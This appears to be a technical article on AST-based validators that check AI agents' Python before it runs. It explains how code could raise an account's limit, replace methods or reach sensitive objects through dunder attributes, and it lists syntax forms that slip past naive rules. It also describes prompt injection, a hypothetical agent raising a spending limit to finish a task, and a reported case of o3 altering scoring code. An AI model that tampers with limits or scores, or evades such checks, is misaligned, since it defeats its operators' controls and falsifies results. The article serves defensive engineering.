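# Static Checks on Python Written by AI Agents: Rules on Attribute Assignment, Class Changes and Double-Underscore Names

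## What does it mean to check an agent's Python before it runs?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with other software, which acts on each of the model's outputs and adds the result to its next input. Many agents output a structured request to use one named tool, but a code agent outputs code, usually Python, which other software then runs. The host process is the program that calls the model and holds the tools and data, and it often runs the agent's code too.

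Usually no person reads an agent's code before it runs, so many developers use a validator, a program that inspects the source text without running it and accepts or rejects it. Validators for Python often forbid attribute assignment (setting a named field on an object, as in `account.limit = 500`), class mutation (changing a class after its definition, which also changes how its existing instances behave) and dunder names (names with two underscores at each end, such as `__class__`, which Python uses for built-in behavior). How useful these rules are depends on what the code could otherwise access, which depends on why the agent writes code and where the code runs.

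### Why some agents write code

The usual alternative is a tool call in JSON, a text format for structured data. The model emits something like `{"tool": "pay", "amount": 40}`, and the host looks up the tool and calls the function itself. Ran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CaveAgent*, point out what the format lacks. A JSON call has no loops, conditions or variables, so a job with several dependent steps needs several rounds of model output, and each intermediate result has to go back into the model's context as text. A code agent can just write the loop:

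```python
for amount in [40, 60, 25]:
    account.pay(amount)
```

Wang, Chen and colleagues ran an early test of the idea in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024). They gave 17 models 82 tasks that typically need several tools, and compared Python, JSON and plain text. Python had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a GPT-4 release from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks in Python, 53.7% in text and 52.4% in JSON.

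Those models are long out of date, and the newer evidence is more mixed. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats on 309 function-calling problems and found that 11 of 14 models did at least as well with Python as with JSON. Two GPT-5.6 models gained 10.6 percentage points, but most of the other gains were within the margins of error, which were about four or five points. Three OpenAI models lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote the two characters `\n` where a line break belonged, which caused syntax errors.

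The case for having agents write scripts instead of calling tools directly is probably stronger on cost than on accuracy, at least for some workloads. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, gives the example of checking 20 employees against their budgets. Direct calls take 20 round trips through the model and put thousands of expense items in its context. One script can do all 20 lookups and return only the names of those who overspent. In Anthropic's internal tests, the feature cut billed input by about 38% on a benchmark with 75 tools and left accuracy unchanged. On another benchmark, where each turn needed only one or two calls in sequence, it raised the cost by about 8%.

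None of these benefits requires the agent's code to run inside the host. Patel and colleagues ran their scripts in a subprocess, and Anthropic runs Claude's code in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the files and network.

### Why the code often runs inside the host process

In-process execution means running the agent's code inside the host process, where both share the same objects and memory. The most obvious reason to do this is that it takes almost no work. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes the simplest design, in which the application runs the model's text directly on the server with `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, from the documentation for version 1.13.0 of its agent library smolagents, states that agent code runs in the developer's environment by default. Running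 the code elsewhere requires building images, installing packages a second time and deciding which credentials to send along.

Shared objects are the more interesting reason, because some recent systems depend on them. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which an agent is itself a Python object and its code works on the application's live data. If a method is given a list of a hundred numbers, the model receives a short preview with the list's type, its length and a few items from each end, while the variable in its code refers to the whole list. This also works for a table of several million rows, which would never fit in a prompt. Temporary variables disappear when the method returns, but changes the code makes through the agent object or library calls can persist, as in any Python program. The framework rejects calls to `eval`, `exec`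 and `compile`, which turn text into running code, but it allows changes to live objects by design.

Ran and colleagues go further and let several agents share one Python runtime. In their toy simulation of a town, one agent modifies a global weather object and all the residents observe the change at once, without passing messages. This is convenient, but a bad change would also reach every resident at once.

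Speed is the reason with the clearest numbers, but it may be the weakest. Pydantic's Monty is a restricted interpreter, meaning one that runs only a chosen part of Python and applies its own checks. Its product page lists start times of 195 milliseconds for a local Docker container, 1,500 for a remote sandboxing service and 0.8 for Monty. These are a vendor's figures, and the comparison is uneven because Monty's sandboxes come from a pool that the application has already started, while the others start from nothing. That pool consists of worker subprocesses, which are separate from the host. The figures therefore support avoiding a fresh container for every snippet, but they don't show that agent code has to share the host's memory to be fast.

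### An account, and the Python around it

Take a host that lets an agent pay small bills. It defines an account and hands it to the agent's code under the name `account`:

```python
class Account:
    def __init__(self, balance, limit):
        self.balance = balance
        self.limit = limit

    def pay(self, amount):
        if amount > self.limit:
            raise ValueError("amount is above the limit")
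        self.balance = self.balance - amount

account = Account(balance=2000, limit=100)
```

The method `pay` refuses any amount above the limit, here 100. The developer's intention is that the agent can spend money only in this way. The example needs six pieces of Python vocabulary:

- An object is a value that bundles data with the functions that work on it. `account = Account(balance=2000, limit=100)` creates one and gives it a name.
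- An attribute is a named field on an object. `account.balance` reads one and yields 2000. A method such as `pay` is an attribute too, one that holds a function.
- A class is the definition that objects of one kind share. `type(account)` yields the class `Account`.
- A module is a unit of code that a program can load. `import math` loads one, and its contents then become available as attributes, such as `math.sqrt`.
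- A built-in function is one that Python supplies without any import. `len([40, 60, 25])` calls one and yields 3.
- A dunder name gives access to the language's own machinery. `account.__class__` yields `Account`, the same class that `type` found.

Unlike some stricter languages, Python does not by default prevent the agent from changing `limit`. Any code with a reference to `account` can set `account.limit`, and `pay` compares the amount with the value at the time of the check. Classes are objects too, so code can also set `Account.pay = other_function`, after which every existing account uses the new function.

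A validator has to recognise such lines without running them, and for that it uses the abstract syntax tree (AST), the tree of statements and expressions that a parser builds from source text. Python documentation's *ast* describes the standard module for this job: `ast.parse()` produces the tree, and the built-in `compile()` can turn the tree into executable code later. Parsing alone runs nothing. For `account.limit = 500` the tree looks like this, without the outer node that wraps every program:

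```
Assign(
    targets=[
        Attribute(
            value=Name(id='account', ctx=Load()),
            attr='limit',
            ctx=Store())],
    value=Constant(value=500))
```

The outermost node is an assignment. Its target is an attribute named `limit` on whatever the name `account` refers to, and its value is the constant 500. The `ctx` entries record how the program uses each part. `Load` means that Python reads the variable `account`, and `Store` means that it writes to the attribute. In `print(account.limit)`, the attribute node would have `Load` instead, so a validator can distinguish a write from a read. The tree doesn't show what `account` will be when the program runs. It would have the same shape whether the object were a bank account or a chart whose axis limit the agent wanted to adjust.

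### Where unwanted code comes from

The code these checks catch is often a plain mistake. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) reports on control functions written by models, which go through 29 static checks before anything runs. Although nobody had attacked the models, they occasionally accessed double-underscore attributes or stored a value on the function object itself, with lines like `heuristic.prev_hr = val`. Plenty of human programmers also attach values to functions because it is a handy way to remember them between calls.

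Other mistakes are unrelated to security. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) deals with scripts for chip-design software whose Python interface exposes functions that may not exist at run time. An agent could call an invented function and see no error in its own tests. The paper's checker extracts the calls from the AST and reports invented functions, wrong keyword arguments and two other kinds of misuse to the agent. It flagged none of 158 reference solutions, but it may still raise false alarms on other code.

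Prompt injection is different because it involves an adversary. Text in the agent's input makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. Hugging Face gives the example of an agent that browses the web and lands on a malicious page. In the account example, the text could be a line in an invoice telling the agent to raise the limit and pay a stranger. NVIDIA notes that if the application runs the resulting code through `eval` on its server, the attacker may compromise the application, and possibly the operating system and other users.

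The remaining source is a model that tampers with its surroundings to finish a task. Suppose the user wants a bill of 300 paid. The agent calls `account.pay(300)` and gets the error "amount is above the limit". It might report the problem to the user, or it might write `account.limit = 300` and try again. In the second case, no outsider is involved and the model hasn't misunderstood Python. Hugging Face's list of causes includes compromised models and members of the public who abuse an exposed agent, but not this.

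Developers usually design code agents so that the model responds to errors by changing the code, which leaves room for tampering. *STELP* (2026) presents a system for checking and running model-written programs. In one benign case, the system blocked a dunder call and turned the exception into written feedback, and the model, Llama 3.3 70B, produced a safe version with the same logic. An error from `pay` reaches the model in much the same way, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee a fix that the developer would accept.

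A validator treats a forbidden line the same way whether it comes from a model's mistake, an attacker, or a model intent on finishing its task. But a model that has made a mistake isn't trying to get past the check. An attacker may know the rules and write around them, and a model intent on finishing its task can use the refusal message to do the same. A rule that catches nearly every accident could therefore still be weak against the other two.

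### Where a rule can act

A developer can enforce a rule by checking the source code before it runs. *SpatialClaw* (2026), a system for spatial reasoning, works this way. Its analyser searches the AST of each piece of code and rejects file access, network access, `exec`, `eval` and certain imports. A second pass searches the text for patterns that the tree search may miss. After a rejection, the agent gets the error message and can revise its code within the same step. In the account example, such a check would find the assignment to `account.limit` and reject the whole program, so even the harmless lines above it would not run. The check takes little compute and a rejected program leaves no half-finished work, but the check can use only the source text.

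A guard can also enforce a rule during execution. It is a function that checks one operation, such as an attribute read or write, as it happens. Because the guard receives the actual object, it can refuse a write to the limit of a bank account and allow a write to the limit of a chart. The smolagents local executor is a restricted interpreter that applies its checks in this way. However, if a guard refuses the fifth line of a program, any payments made by the first four lines have already gone out. A guard also can only check operations that pass through it.

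OS-level isolation means limits that the kernel, a container or a virtual machine sets on what a whole process can reach, regardless of the code it runs. Hugging Face calls isolation from the local environment the only way to run model-written code securely, and NVIDIA considers filters inside the application rarely sufficient and usually possible to bypass. Whether isolation protects the account depends on where the boundary is. In Anthropic's arrangement, the agent's code runs in a container and pauses at each tool call while the developer's own software does the work. An agent there could request a payment of 300, but the host's `pay` would refuse it, because the real account and its limit never enter the container. If the developer instead puts the host and the agent's code in the same container, `account.limit = 500` still succeeds, because the container has no rule against an ordinary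 write to the process's own memory.

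## What harm are the three rules meant to prevent?

The line `account.limit = 500` contains no import and no function call, so a validator that searched only for dangerous functions would accept it. Yet it removes the one protection the account has. Suppose the host runs these lines one at a time:

```python
account.pay(300)      # ValueError: amount is above the limit
account.limit = 500
account.pay(300)      # succeeds, and the balance falls to 1700
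```

The check in `pay` still runs, but it uses the new limit. Python raises no error and keeps no record of the old value, so the host can't detect the change unless it has stored the proper limit elsewhere.

A write can also falsify a record. For example, `account.balance = 50000` moves no money, but every later calculation that uses the balance will be wrong, and so will whatever the host reports to the user.

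### Replacing a method on one object

Code can assign to a method in the same way as to any other attribute:

```python
def fake_pay(amount):
    return "paid"

account.pay = fake_pay
```

The harm comes after the agent's code has run, when the user approves a bill of 80 and the host calls `account.pay(80)`. That call now runs the agent's function, which leaves the balance unchanged and returns without an error, so the host marks the bill as paid. A developer who looks into the missing payment will start with the host code, which nobody has changed.

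This only works because the host and the agent's code share one account object and don't each have a copy.

### How Python finds an attribute

The replacement takes effect because of the order in which Python searches for attributes. Hettinger, in *Descriptor Guide*, part of the official documentation, gives the order in full. For `account.pay` it works like this:

1. Python searches the class `Account` for the name `pay`, then the classes that `Account` inherits from (its base classes), and keeps the first match.
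2. If the match is a data descriptor, Python runs the descriptor's code to get the value, and the search ends. A descriptor is an object in a class that has its own code for handling an attribute. A data descriptor has code for writing or deleting the attribute, and usually for reading it too.
3. Otherwise, Python looks in the object's own dictionary, which for `account` contains `balance` and `limit`. An entry with the right name ends the search.
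4. If the object has no such entry, Python uses the match from the class. If the match is a function, Python turns it into a method, which means that it will pass `account` to the function as the first argument, `self`.
5. If there was no match anywhere, Python calls the class's `__getattr__` method if it has one, and otherwise raises an error.

Python looks for an attribute on the object, then its class, then the base classes, but data descriptors take priority over all of these. Ordinary functions are descriptors too, but they have no code for handling assignment, so an entry on the object takes precedence over them. That is why `account.pay = fake_pay` works for this account only. `fake_pay` takes only `amount` because Python doesn't pass `self` to a function it finds in the object's own dictionary.

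### Why read-only attributes don't settle it

Data descriptors give the developer a way to protect a field. In one of Hettinger's examples, a part in a stock list has a quantity that can't go below zero, and an attempt to create a part with a quantity of -5 raises an error. The most common data descriptor is a property, which runs a function whenever code reads the attribute. The developer of the account could store the limit under the name `_limit` and add this to the class:

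```python
    @property
    def limit(self):
        return self._limit
```

Now `account.limit = 500` raises an error because the property has no setter. But `account._limit = 500` still has to succeed, because the constructor stores the value in the same way. The leading underscore marks an attribute as internal only by convention. The Python 1.4 documentation, from the 1990s, already stated that nothing in the language can enforce data hiding.

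Another option is `__slots__`, which lists the only fields a class's objects may have. If it lists `balance` and `_limit`, the objects have no dictionary of their own, so `account.pay = fake_pay` fails. Assigning to `_limit` still works because it is on the list.

Frozen dataclasses would not fully protect the limit. A dataclass is a class for which Python generates routine methods such as the constructor, and the option `frozen=True` makes any assignment to a field raise an error. Smith warns in *dataclasses*, the feature's documentation, that truly immutable Python objects are impossible and that the option only emulates them. Freezing the account would also be impractical, because `pay` has to write to `balance`. The developer could put the limit in a separate frozen object that the account refers to, but agent code could then make the account refer to a different object with a higher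 limit.

I'd not be too dismissive of these measures, though.

They turn an accidental write into a clear error message, which is often all a developer needs, but they offer little protection when the code's author wants to change the limit.

### Changing a class changes every account

As Python documentation's *Classes* explains, a program creates its classes while it runs and can modify them afterwards. So agent code can also replace `pay` for the whole class:

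```python
def pay(self, amount):
    self.balance = self.balance - amount

Account.pay = pay
```

The new version omits the comparison with the limit. Accounts don't have their own copies of `pay`, so each call uses whatever function the class holds at that moment. If the host process has a thousand customers' accounts in memory, this one assignment removes the limit from all of them, including accounts that the host created earlier and never handed to the agent. It also affects any class that inherits from `Account` without defining its own `pay`. The only calls it doesn't affect are those on an account with its own `pay` entry and those made by code that had already saved the old method.

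The agent doesn't need to know the name of the class, because `type(account)` returns it.

Class mutation also defeats the protections from the previous section. A property is stored on the class, so `Account.limit = 500` replaces it with a plain number, and `pay` then uses 500 as the limit for every account. `__slots__` restricts the fields of individual objects but doesn't stop code from replacing a method on the class.

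A replaced method can also leak information. Python passes the account to the new function as `self`, so when the host makes a payment for another customer, the agent's function can read that customer's balance. The agent's code only has to assign the new function to `pay`, because the host's usual call then runs it.

Python doesn't allow such changes to most built-in types. `list.append = other_function` raises an error, as do similar assignments to the types for integers, text and dictionaries. Agent code therefore can't redefine how Python adds two integers. Classes written in Python, including the host's own and many in libraries, usually have no such protection.

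### Modules are shared objects too

Python normally loads a module once per process and gives the same module object to every part of the program that imports it. Suppose the host calculates charges with a module called `fees` that the agent's code can also import. If the agent's code runs `fees.rate = 0`, the host will get a rate of 0 the next time it looks up `fees.rate`. Host code that ran `from fees import rate` earlier has its own reference to the old value and keeps using it. The program may then apply the new rate in some places and the old one in others, which makes the fault hard to trace.

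Built-in functions such as `len` are also stored in a module, `builtins`. Code that can access this module can replace `len` for most of the process, even though it can't change the list type.

Grading software is exposed in the same way if it shares a process with the agent's code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents cases where OpenAI's o3 model altered the scoring code or the time measurement in its own process to get a better result. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, found that protecting one evaluator class's methods still left modules it shared with the agent's code open to change. The audit did not show models exploiting this in normal runs.

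A rule about classes alone would not be enough to protect a score or a payment, because the host has to protect every object that the calculation depends on. A program that uses large libraries has many such objects.

### Dunder names as paths between objects

The rule on dunder names mostly limits what code can reach. The Python documentation's *Data model* describes all data in a program as objects or relations between objects, and code as objects too. A running program is therefore a graph whose nodes are objects and whose edges are the references between them. The account has an edge to its balance and another to its class. Functions, classes and modules are nodes too.

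Agent code starts with a small set S of objects that the host gives it, and it can follow a set E of references from one object to another. The reachable set R contains S and every object that the code can get to from S by following references in E. A host can make R smaller by giving the agent fewer objects, which shrinks S, or by blocking references, which shrinks E. The rule on double-underscore names blocks references.

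Withholding a name from the agent's code doesn't remove the object it refers to. Suppose the host gives the agent `account` and a few harmless functions but leaves out `open`, the built-in function that opens files. The function still exists in the process because the host and its libraries need it. If a chain of references leads from `account` to `open`, the agent's code can call `open` even though the host left it out.

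The account's ordinary attributes lead to two numbers and a method, so they offer little. Dunder attributes lead much further:

- `account.__class__` leads from the account to `Account`.
- Other dunder names lead from a class to its base classes, and from a base class to other classes that inherit from it. Every class ultimately inherits from one called `object`, so this connects classes that have nothing to do with one another.
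- A function written in Python has a reference to the global names of the module that defined it. These include the module's settings and whatever it has imported, which may well include functions for files or other programs.

A harmless-looking value can therefore be a starting point for reaching much of the process. Even the number 40 has a class.

Forbidding dunder names blocks many of these edges, but not all. `type(account)` still returns the account's class. If a module called `report` contains `import os`, then `report.os` gives access to Python's module for working with the operating system without using a double underscore. How much the rule achieves depends on which objects the host exposes, since a plain account has few ordinary edges and a large library may have thousands.

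Dunder names also define how an object behaves under Python's operators. For example, `==` calls a method named `__eq__`. If the host compares an object from the agent's code with an expected answer, a method that the agent wrote may determine whether they count as equal. The result is then unreliable, even though the host's comparison is written correctly.

### What an attacker could gain

Most of the examples so far, including the raised limit, the unpaid bill and the altered score, damage integrity, meaning that the host ends up with false data or takes actions that its developer meant to prevent. The agent's code can do this damage using only the host's objects. If a line in an invoice leads the model to raise the limit and pay a stranger 300, the attack is complete once `pay` returns.

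A rule against attribute assignment doesn't keep secrets confidential, because code can read them without assigning to anything. The host's global names may include the password for the bank's payment service or a list of other customers. If the agent's code prints the password, the password goes into the model's next input, and injected instructions could make the model send it out in a payment reference or a web request. The dunder rule blocks some of the paths to such secrets, and the class rule helps stop code from replacing methods with ones that read other customers' data.

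An escape happens when restricted code gains access that its restrictions should have denied. In the most serious kind, the code goes through Python objects to reach a function that opens files, starts programs or makes network connections, and uses it with all the permissions of the host process. The attacker may then be able to read files that the host never loaded, or install software that keeps running after the host stops. The dunder rule is mainly meant to prevent this kind of escape.

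How these harms rank depends on the system. On a developer's laptop, the worst is probably access to the machine, which holds private files and login details. For a payment service in a nearly empty container, the limit on the account may matter more than anything on the disk.

### What the rules cost

Of the three rules, the one on attribute assignment blocks the most legitimate code, because ordinary Python assigns attributes so often. A typical constructor consists of lines like `self.balance = balance`, so a validator that rejected every attribute assignment would reject the `Account` class. It would also reject a typical small class that an agent wrote for a route planner or a game.

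The rule against attribute assignment also blocks some data analysis code. In pandas, a widely used library for tables, `table.columns = ["date", "amount"]` renames the columns, and `table.amount = table.amount.abs()` replaces an existing column with its absolute values. The second assignment can also be written with brackets, as `table["amount"] = table["amount"].abs()`, which the parser represents as a different kind of node, so the rule allows it. An agent that receives a clear error message can usually switch to that form, but it needs another attempt.

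An agent can also rewrite some classes to follow the rules. Python can generate a constructor from a list of field names and types, as Smith's documentation shows, so the agent's source needs neither `self.balance = balance` nor the name `__init__`. This works only if the validator allows the `dataclasses` module, and it doesn't help with methods like `pay` that update a field later.

A rule against changing classes and modules would block much less legitimate code if a validator could apply it without also forbidding assignments to ordinary objects. Agents seldom need to replace a method on a class, although programmers do it in tests, and some libraries keep their settings on objects inside a module. For example, `pd.options.display.max_rows = 50` only sets how many rows pandas prints. But `Account.pay = f` and `account.pay = f` have the same form in the syntax tree, so a validator that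 can't tell which names refer to classes has to guess from the spelling or forbid both.

How much harmless code the dunder rule blocks depends on its exceptions, which differ between published rule sets. Agent-defined classes commonly need `__init__`, and model-written scripts often use `type(x).__name__` to print a type's name or `pd.__version__` to check a library's version. `__name__` and `__version__` normally return plain text, which gives no access to anything sensitive by itself, whereas `__class__` returns an actual class object. A short list of permitted names can therefore allow much of this harmless code at little risk, provided that the developer checks what each name gives access to.

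| Rule | Harm it is meant to prevent | Legitimate code lost |
|---|---|---|
| No attribute assignment | False data on objects that the host shares with the agent: a raised limit, a wrong balance, a replaced method | Constructors and methods that write to `self`; pandas assignments such as `table.columns = [...]` and `table.amount = ...` |
| No changes to classes or modules | The same damage to every instance of a class or every user of a module, including altered scores; replaced methods that read other customers' data | Library settings such as `pd.options.display.max_rows = 50`; temporary replacements in tests |
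| No dunder names | Access to secrets in module globals; escape to files, programs and the network; objects that distort the host's comparisons | Agent-defined classes with `__init__` or `__eq__`; harmless reads such as `type(x).__name__` and `pd.__version__` |

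## How does a validator reach its verdict from the source text?

To enforce a rule such as "no attribute assignment", a validator needs the rule in terms of the syntax tree. A careful validator works in five steps:

1. Parse the source text into a tree, and reject the program if the parser reports a syntax error.
2. Visit every node of the tree, including those inside function bodies and arguments.
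3. Reject the program if it contains a type of node that isn't on a list of permitted types.
4. Apply the rules on names, attributes, assignment targets, calls and imports.
5. Compile the same tree that passed the checks, and run the result.

Parsing runs none of the agent's code, but it can still crash the Python interpreter. According to Python's documentation, a large or complex enough string can do this because Python's compiler for syntax trees has a limited stack depth. If the validator runs inside the host process, the host crashes too. Capping the program's length makes a crash less likely, and parsing in a separate process would keep the host running.

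For the second step, the `ast` module has `ast.walk()` and `NodeVisitor`. `ast.walk()` yields every node in no specified order, so a rule can use only the node itself and whatever is below it in the tree. `NodeVisitor` is a class to which the developer adds a method for each type of node, such as `visit_Call` for function calls. It suits rules that depend on where a line is, for example inside a class. However, once the developer has written `visit_Call`, Python no longer visits the nodes inside a call unless that method does so explicitly. If it doesn't, a validator checking `print(setattr(account, "limit", 500))` would inspect the call to `print` but skip the call to `setattr`, the built-in function that sets an attribute by name.

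The last step matters because the host should run exactly what the validator checked. If the host passes the original text to another interpreter, that interpreter parses it again and may use a different version of Python. Turning the checked tree back into text with `ast.unparse()` can also change what runs. *Fix ast.unparse for lazy import statements*, a change to CPython, the standard Python interpreter, corrects a bug that turned `lazy import` statements, a new feature, into regular imports. The bug probably didn't weaken security, but it made the new text behave differently from the checked tree.

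Compiling can also fail after parsing succeeds. For instance, `return 42` outside a function produces a valid tree, and only the compiler reports an error. The host should treat this error as a rejection as well.

### Why searching the text is weaker

A text search is quicker to write than a tree walk. Suppose a developer searches each program for `account.limit =`. The search matches both of these lines, although neither changes the account:

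```python
# never write account.limit = 500
note = "account.limit = 500"
```

The parser discards the comment and stores the string as a constant, so a rule on attribute nodes ignores both.

The search also misses real writes. Python ignores spaces around the dot, so `account . limit = 500` raises the limit without matching the pattern. So does `account.ｌimit = 500`, where the first letter of the field is a full-width "l" from a set of characters made for East Asian text. Python converts identifiers to a standard Unicode form, called NFKC, while parsing them, so the attribute node in the tree contains the plain name `limit`. A text search would have to reproduce the parser's rules to catch these writes, so the developer might as well use the parser.

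The syntax tree can miss attribute reads written inside strings. In an f-string such as `f"{account.limit}"`, Python parses the part in braces as code, so the tree contains an ordinary attribute node for `limit`. But `"{0.limit}".format(account)` reads the same attribute, and the tree shows only a string constant and a call to a method named `format`. A validator can forbid that method by name. RestrictedPython, a library that defines a permitted subset of Python and checks code against it, also has a default guard for attribute reads that refuses `format`, among other methods, according to the library's *Policies & builtins*.

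SpatialClaw's second pass over the text can find suspicious content inside strings, though it may also raise false alarms on harmless ones.

### One rule for every kind of write

The obvious way to forbid attribute assignment is to look for `Assign` statements whose target is an attribute. All of the following lines get past that rule, and the comments name the node that the parser produces:

```python
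account.limit += 400                  # AugAssign
account.limit: int = 500              # AnnAssign
left, account.limit = 0, 500          # Assign, but its target is a Tuple
for account.limit in [500]: pass      # For
with source as account.limit: pass    # With
[0 for account.limit in [500]]        # ListComp
del account.limit                     # Delete
```

Python permits an attribute as a loop variable. The loop on the fourth line assigns each item of the list to the attribute in turn, leaving the limit at 500. The list comprehension two lines below does the same in a single expression, so a host that accepts only expressions isn't safe from writes either.

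A developer could easily miss the `with` form even after reading the Python documentation. Its description of that node mentions only names, tuples and lists as targets, but the grammar on the same page allows any expression there.

A validator can catch all of these cases by rejecting any attribute node whose context field isn't `Load`. The field is `Load` for reads, `Store` for writes and `Del` for deletions. In the first six lines above, the node for `account.limit` has the context `Store`, and in the last it has `Del`. The validator doesn't need to check what kind of statement surrounds the node.

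Deletion belongs in the rule because it can change a value as well as remove one. Suppose the developer sets a limit of 1,000 on the class `Account` and a limit of 100 on the object `account`. After `del account.limit`, Python uses the class's limit, so the agent can spend up to 1,000 at a time. RestrictedPython rewrites code so that attribute writes and deletions pass through the same guard.

The contexts have a few quirks that affect rules built on them:

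- `account.limit: int`, without a value, has the context `Store` even though it assigns nothing. The rule rejects this harmless annotation.
- `account.limit += 400` reads the limit before writing it, but the tree has only one attribute node for it, marked `Store`. A rule about reads that looked only for `Load` would miss this one.
- In `account.history[0] = 0`, the outermost part of the target is the item in brackets. That node is a `Subscript` with the context `Store`, while the node for `account.history` has `Load`. The attribute rule accepts the line, although it changes data that belongs to the account.

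### Attribute names without an attribute node

Some syntax reads an attribute without producing an attribute node at all. The `match` statement, which compares a value with a series of patterns, is the best example:

```python
match account:
    case Account(__class__=c):
        print(c)
```

Python checks that `account` is an instance of `Account`, reads its `__class__` attribute and stores the result in `c`. The tree for the pattern looks like this:

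```
MatchClass(
    cls=Name(id='Account', ctx=Load()),
    kwd_attrs=['__class__'],
    kwd_patterns=[MatchAs(name='c')])
```

The attribute name is a plain string in a list called `kwd_attrs`, so a validator that checks for dunder names only in `Attribute` and `Name` nodes will miss it.

Imports have the same gap. `from math import __spec__` reads an attribute of the module `math` that gives access to Python's import machinery. The parser stores `__spec__` as a string in an `alias` node, so a rule that permits imports from `math` and checks only attribute nodes would accept the line.

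Names also appear as strings in function and class definitions, parameters, keyword arguments, `global` statements and `except ... as` clauses. Most of these name variables, not attributes, but the dunder rule must also cover method names in class definitions, such as `__eq__`. The safest approach is to check every string field of every node, except the contents of constants.

### A small validator

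The following validator puts these rules together. It uses only features in the current documentation of the `ast` module.

```python
import ast, builtins

NODES = set("""Module Expr Assign AugAssign AnnAssign Delete For With withitem If
    Pass FunctionDef arguments arg Return Import alias Call keyword Name Attribute
    Subscript Slice Starred Constant JoinedStr FormattedValue List Tuple Dict
    ListComp comprehension BinOp UnaryOp BoolOp Compare Load Store Del Add Sub Mult
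    Div USub And Or Not Eq NotEq Lt LtE Gt GtE In NotIn""".split())
BUILTINS = {"abs", "float", "int", "len", "list", "max", "min", "print", "range",
            "round", "sorted", "str", "sum"}
MODULES = {"math"}

def plain_strings(node):
    if not isinstance(node, ast.Constant):
        for _, value in ast.iter_fields(node):
            for item in value if isinstance(value, list) else [value]:
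                if isinstance(item, str):
                    yield item

def validate(source):
    if len(source) > 20_000:
        raise ValueError("program too long")
    tree = ast.parse(source)
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        kind = type(node).__name__
        if kind not in NODES:
            raise ValueError(f"cannot use {kind}")
        if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute) and not isinstance(node.ctx, ast.Load):
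            raise ValueError(f"cannot change or delete .{node.attr}")
        if (isinstance(node, ast.Name) and hasattr(builtins, node.id)
                and node.id not in BUILTINS):
            raise ValueError(f"cannot use the built-in {node.id}")
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import) and any(a.name not in MODULES for a in node.names):
            raise ValueError("can import only math")
        for name in plain_strings(node):
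            if name.startswith("__") or name in {"format", "format_map"}:
                raise ValueError(f"cannot use the name {name}")
    return compile(tree, "<agent code>", "exec")
```

`NODES` lists the permitted syntax. It includes loops, functions, arithmetic and lists, and omits class definitions, `match`, `try` and much else. `BUILTINS` lists the built-in functions that a program may mention. The validator rejects any other name in Python's `builtins` module, including `setattr`, `eval`, `open` and `type`. `MODULES` contains only `math`, because that module exposes little besides numbers and mathematical functions. Python 3.15 adds a submodule, `math.integer`, of mathematical functions for integers.

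The function `plain_strings` collects the string fields described above. The validator rejects any that begin with two underscores, along with `format` and `format_map`. Constants are exempt, so an agent can still print the text "__class__".

The host would run an accepted program with `exec(validate(source), {"account": account})`. The dictionary gives the agent's code its own set of variables. The validator allows assignment to plain names, so if the host passed its own global variables instead, the agent's code could overwrite any of them with a line such as `fees = 0`.

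The table shows its verdict on ten small programs. The host supplies `account`, `bills`, `chart` and `totals`.

| Program | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `for n in [40, 60, 25]: account.pay(n)` | Accept | Reads the method `pay` and calls it |
| `totals["March"] = 125` | Accept | Writes to an item, which the attribute rule doesn't cover |
| `note = "account.limit = 500"` | Accept | The text is a constant |
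| `left, account.limit = 0, 500` | Reject | Attribute node with the context `Store`, inside a tuple |
| `for account.limit in [500]: pass` | Reject | Attribute node with the context `Store`, as a loop variable |
| `del account.limit` | Reject | Attribute node with the context `Del` |
| `change = setattr` | Reject | Mentions a built-in that isn't on the list, even without calling it |
| `print(account.__class__)` | Reject | Name with two leading underscores |
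| `chart.title = "March bills"` | Reject | Legitimate, but it has the same form as a write to the account |
| `total = sum(n for n in bills)` | Reject | Legitimate, but `GeneratorExp` isn't on the list of node types |

The last rejection rules out code that models often write, such as `sum(n for n in bills)`. The expression in parentheses creates a generator, an object that produces its values one at a time. Generators have an attribute called `gi_frame`, through which a program can reach a record of the code's variables and then Python's built-in functions. The dunder rule wouldn't block `gi_frame`, because its name has no double underscore. The developer could permit generators and forbid `gi_frame` by name, or keep the rejection and let the agent write `sum([n for n in bills])`, which the validator accepts.

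This validator stops at the first problem it finds. A working system should report every problem with its line number, so that the agent can fix them all in one attempt. RestrictedPython's errors include line numbers, as in `Line 3: "_some_attr" is an invalid attribute name because it starts with "_"`. RestrictedPython is also stricter than this validator. It refuses nearly every attribute name that begins with even one underscore, including internal fields such as `_limit`. It applies a similar rule to variable names, and one of its tests checks that code can't override a guard by assigning to a name like `_getattr`.

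### Which attribute writes to permit

Forbidding all attribute writes is simple, but it also stops the agent from setting a chart's title. A developer who wants to permit some writes can list either the variables or the fields that the agent may change.

Listing variables is the weaker option. If the validator permits every write to `chart`, the agent's code can run `chart = account` and then `chart.limit = 500`. This changes `account`, but the validator accepts it because the syntax tree still shows a write to `chart`.

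Listing permitted fields works better. If the validator permits writes to `title` and `columns` on any object, the same trick gives the account a useless title but doesn't change its limit. The developer has to check that no sensitive object uses a permitted field name, which is manageable for a small host but gets harder with every library the agent can use. Listing fields also doesn't help when a harmless object and a sensitive one share a field name, as with the limit of a chart axis and the limit of an account.

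### Whether to permit class definitions

A class definition such as `class Bill:` creates a new class and doesn't by itself change any of the host's classes. The rule on attribute writes already rejects `Account.pay = other_function`, so a validator could permit class definitions and still protect `Account`.

However, the agent's code could define a subclass of `Account` with its own `pay` method that does nothing and returns "paid". An object of that class would pass a check that it is an `Account`. If the host accepted the object back from the agent's code, later payments would silently fail. A host that accepts only numbers and text from the agent's code avoids this problem.

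Permitting definitions is also of limited use while constructors can't write to `self`. The natural exception is to permit `self.x = ...` inside a class that the agent's own program defines. Unfortunately, `self` is an ordinary parameter name, and Python doesn't check what a program passes for it:

```python
class Helper:
    def set(self):
        self.limit = 500

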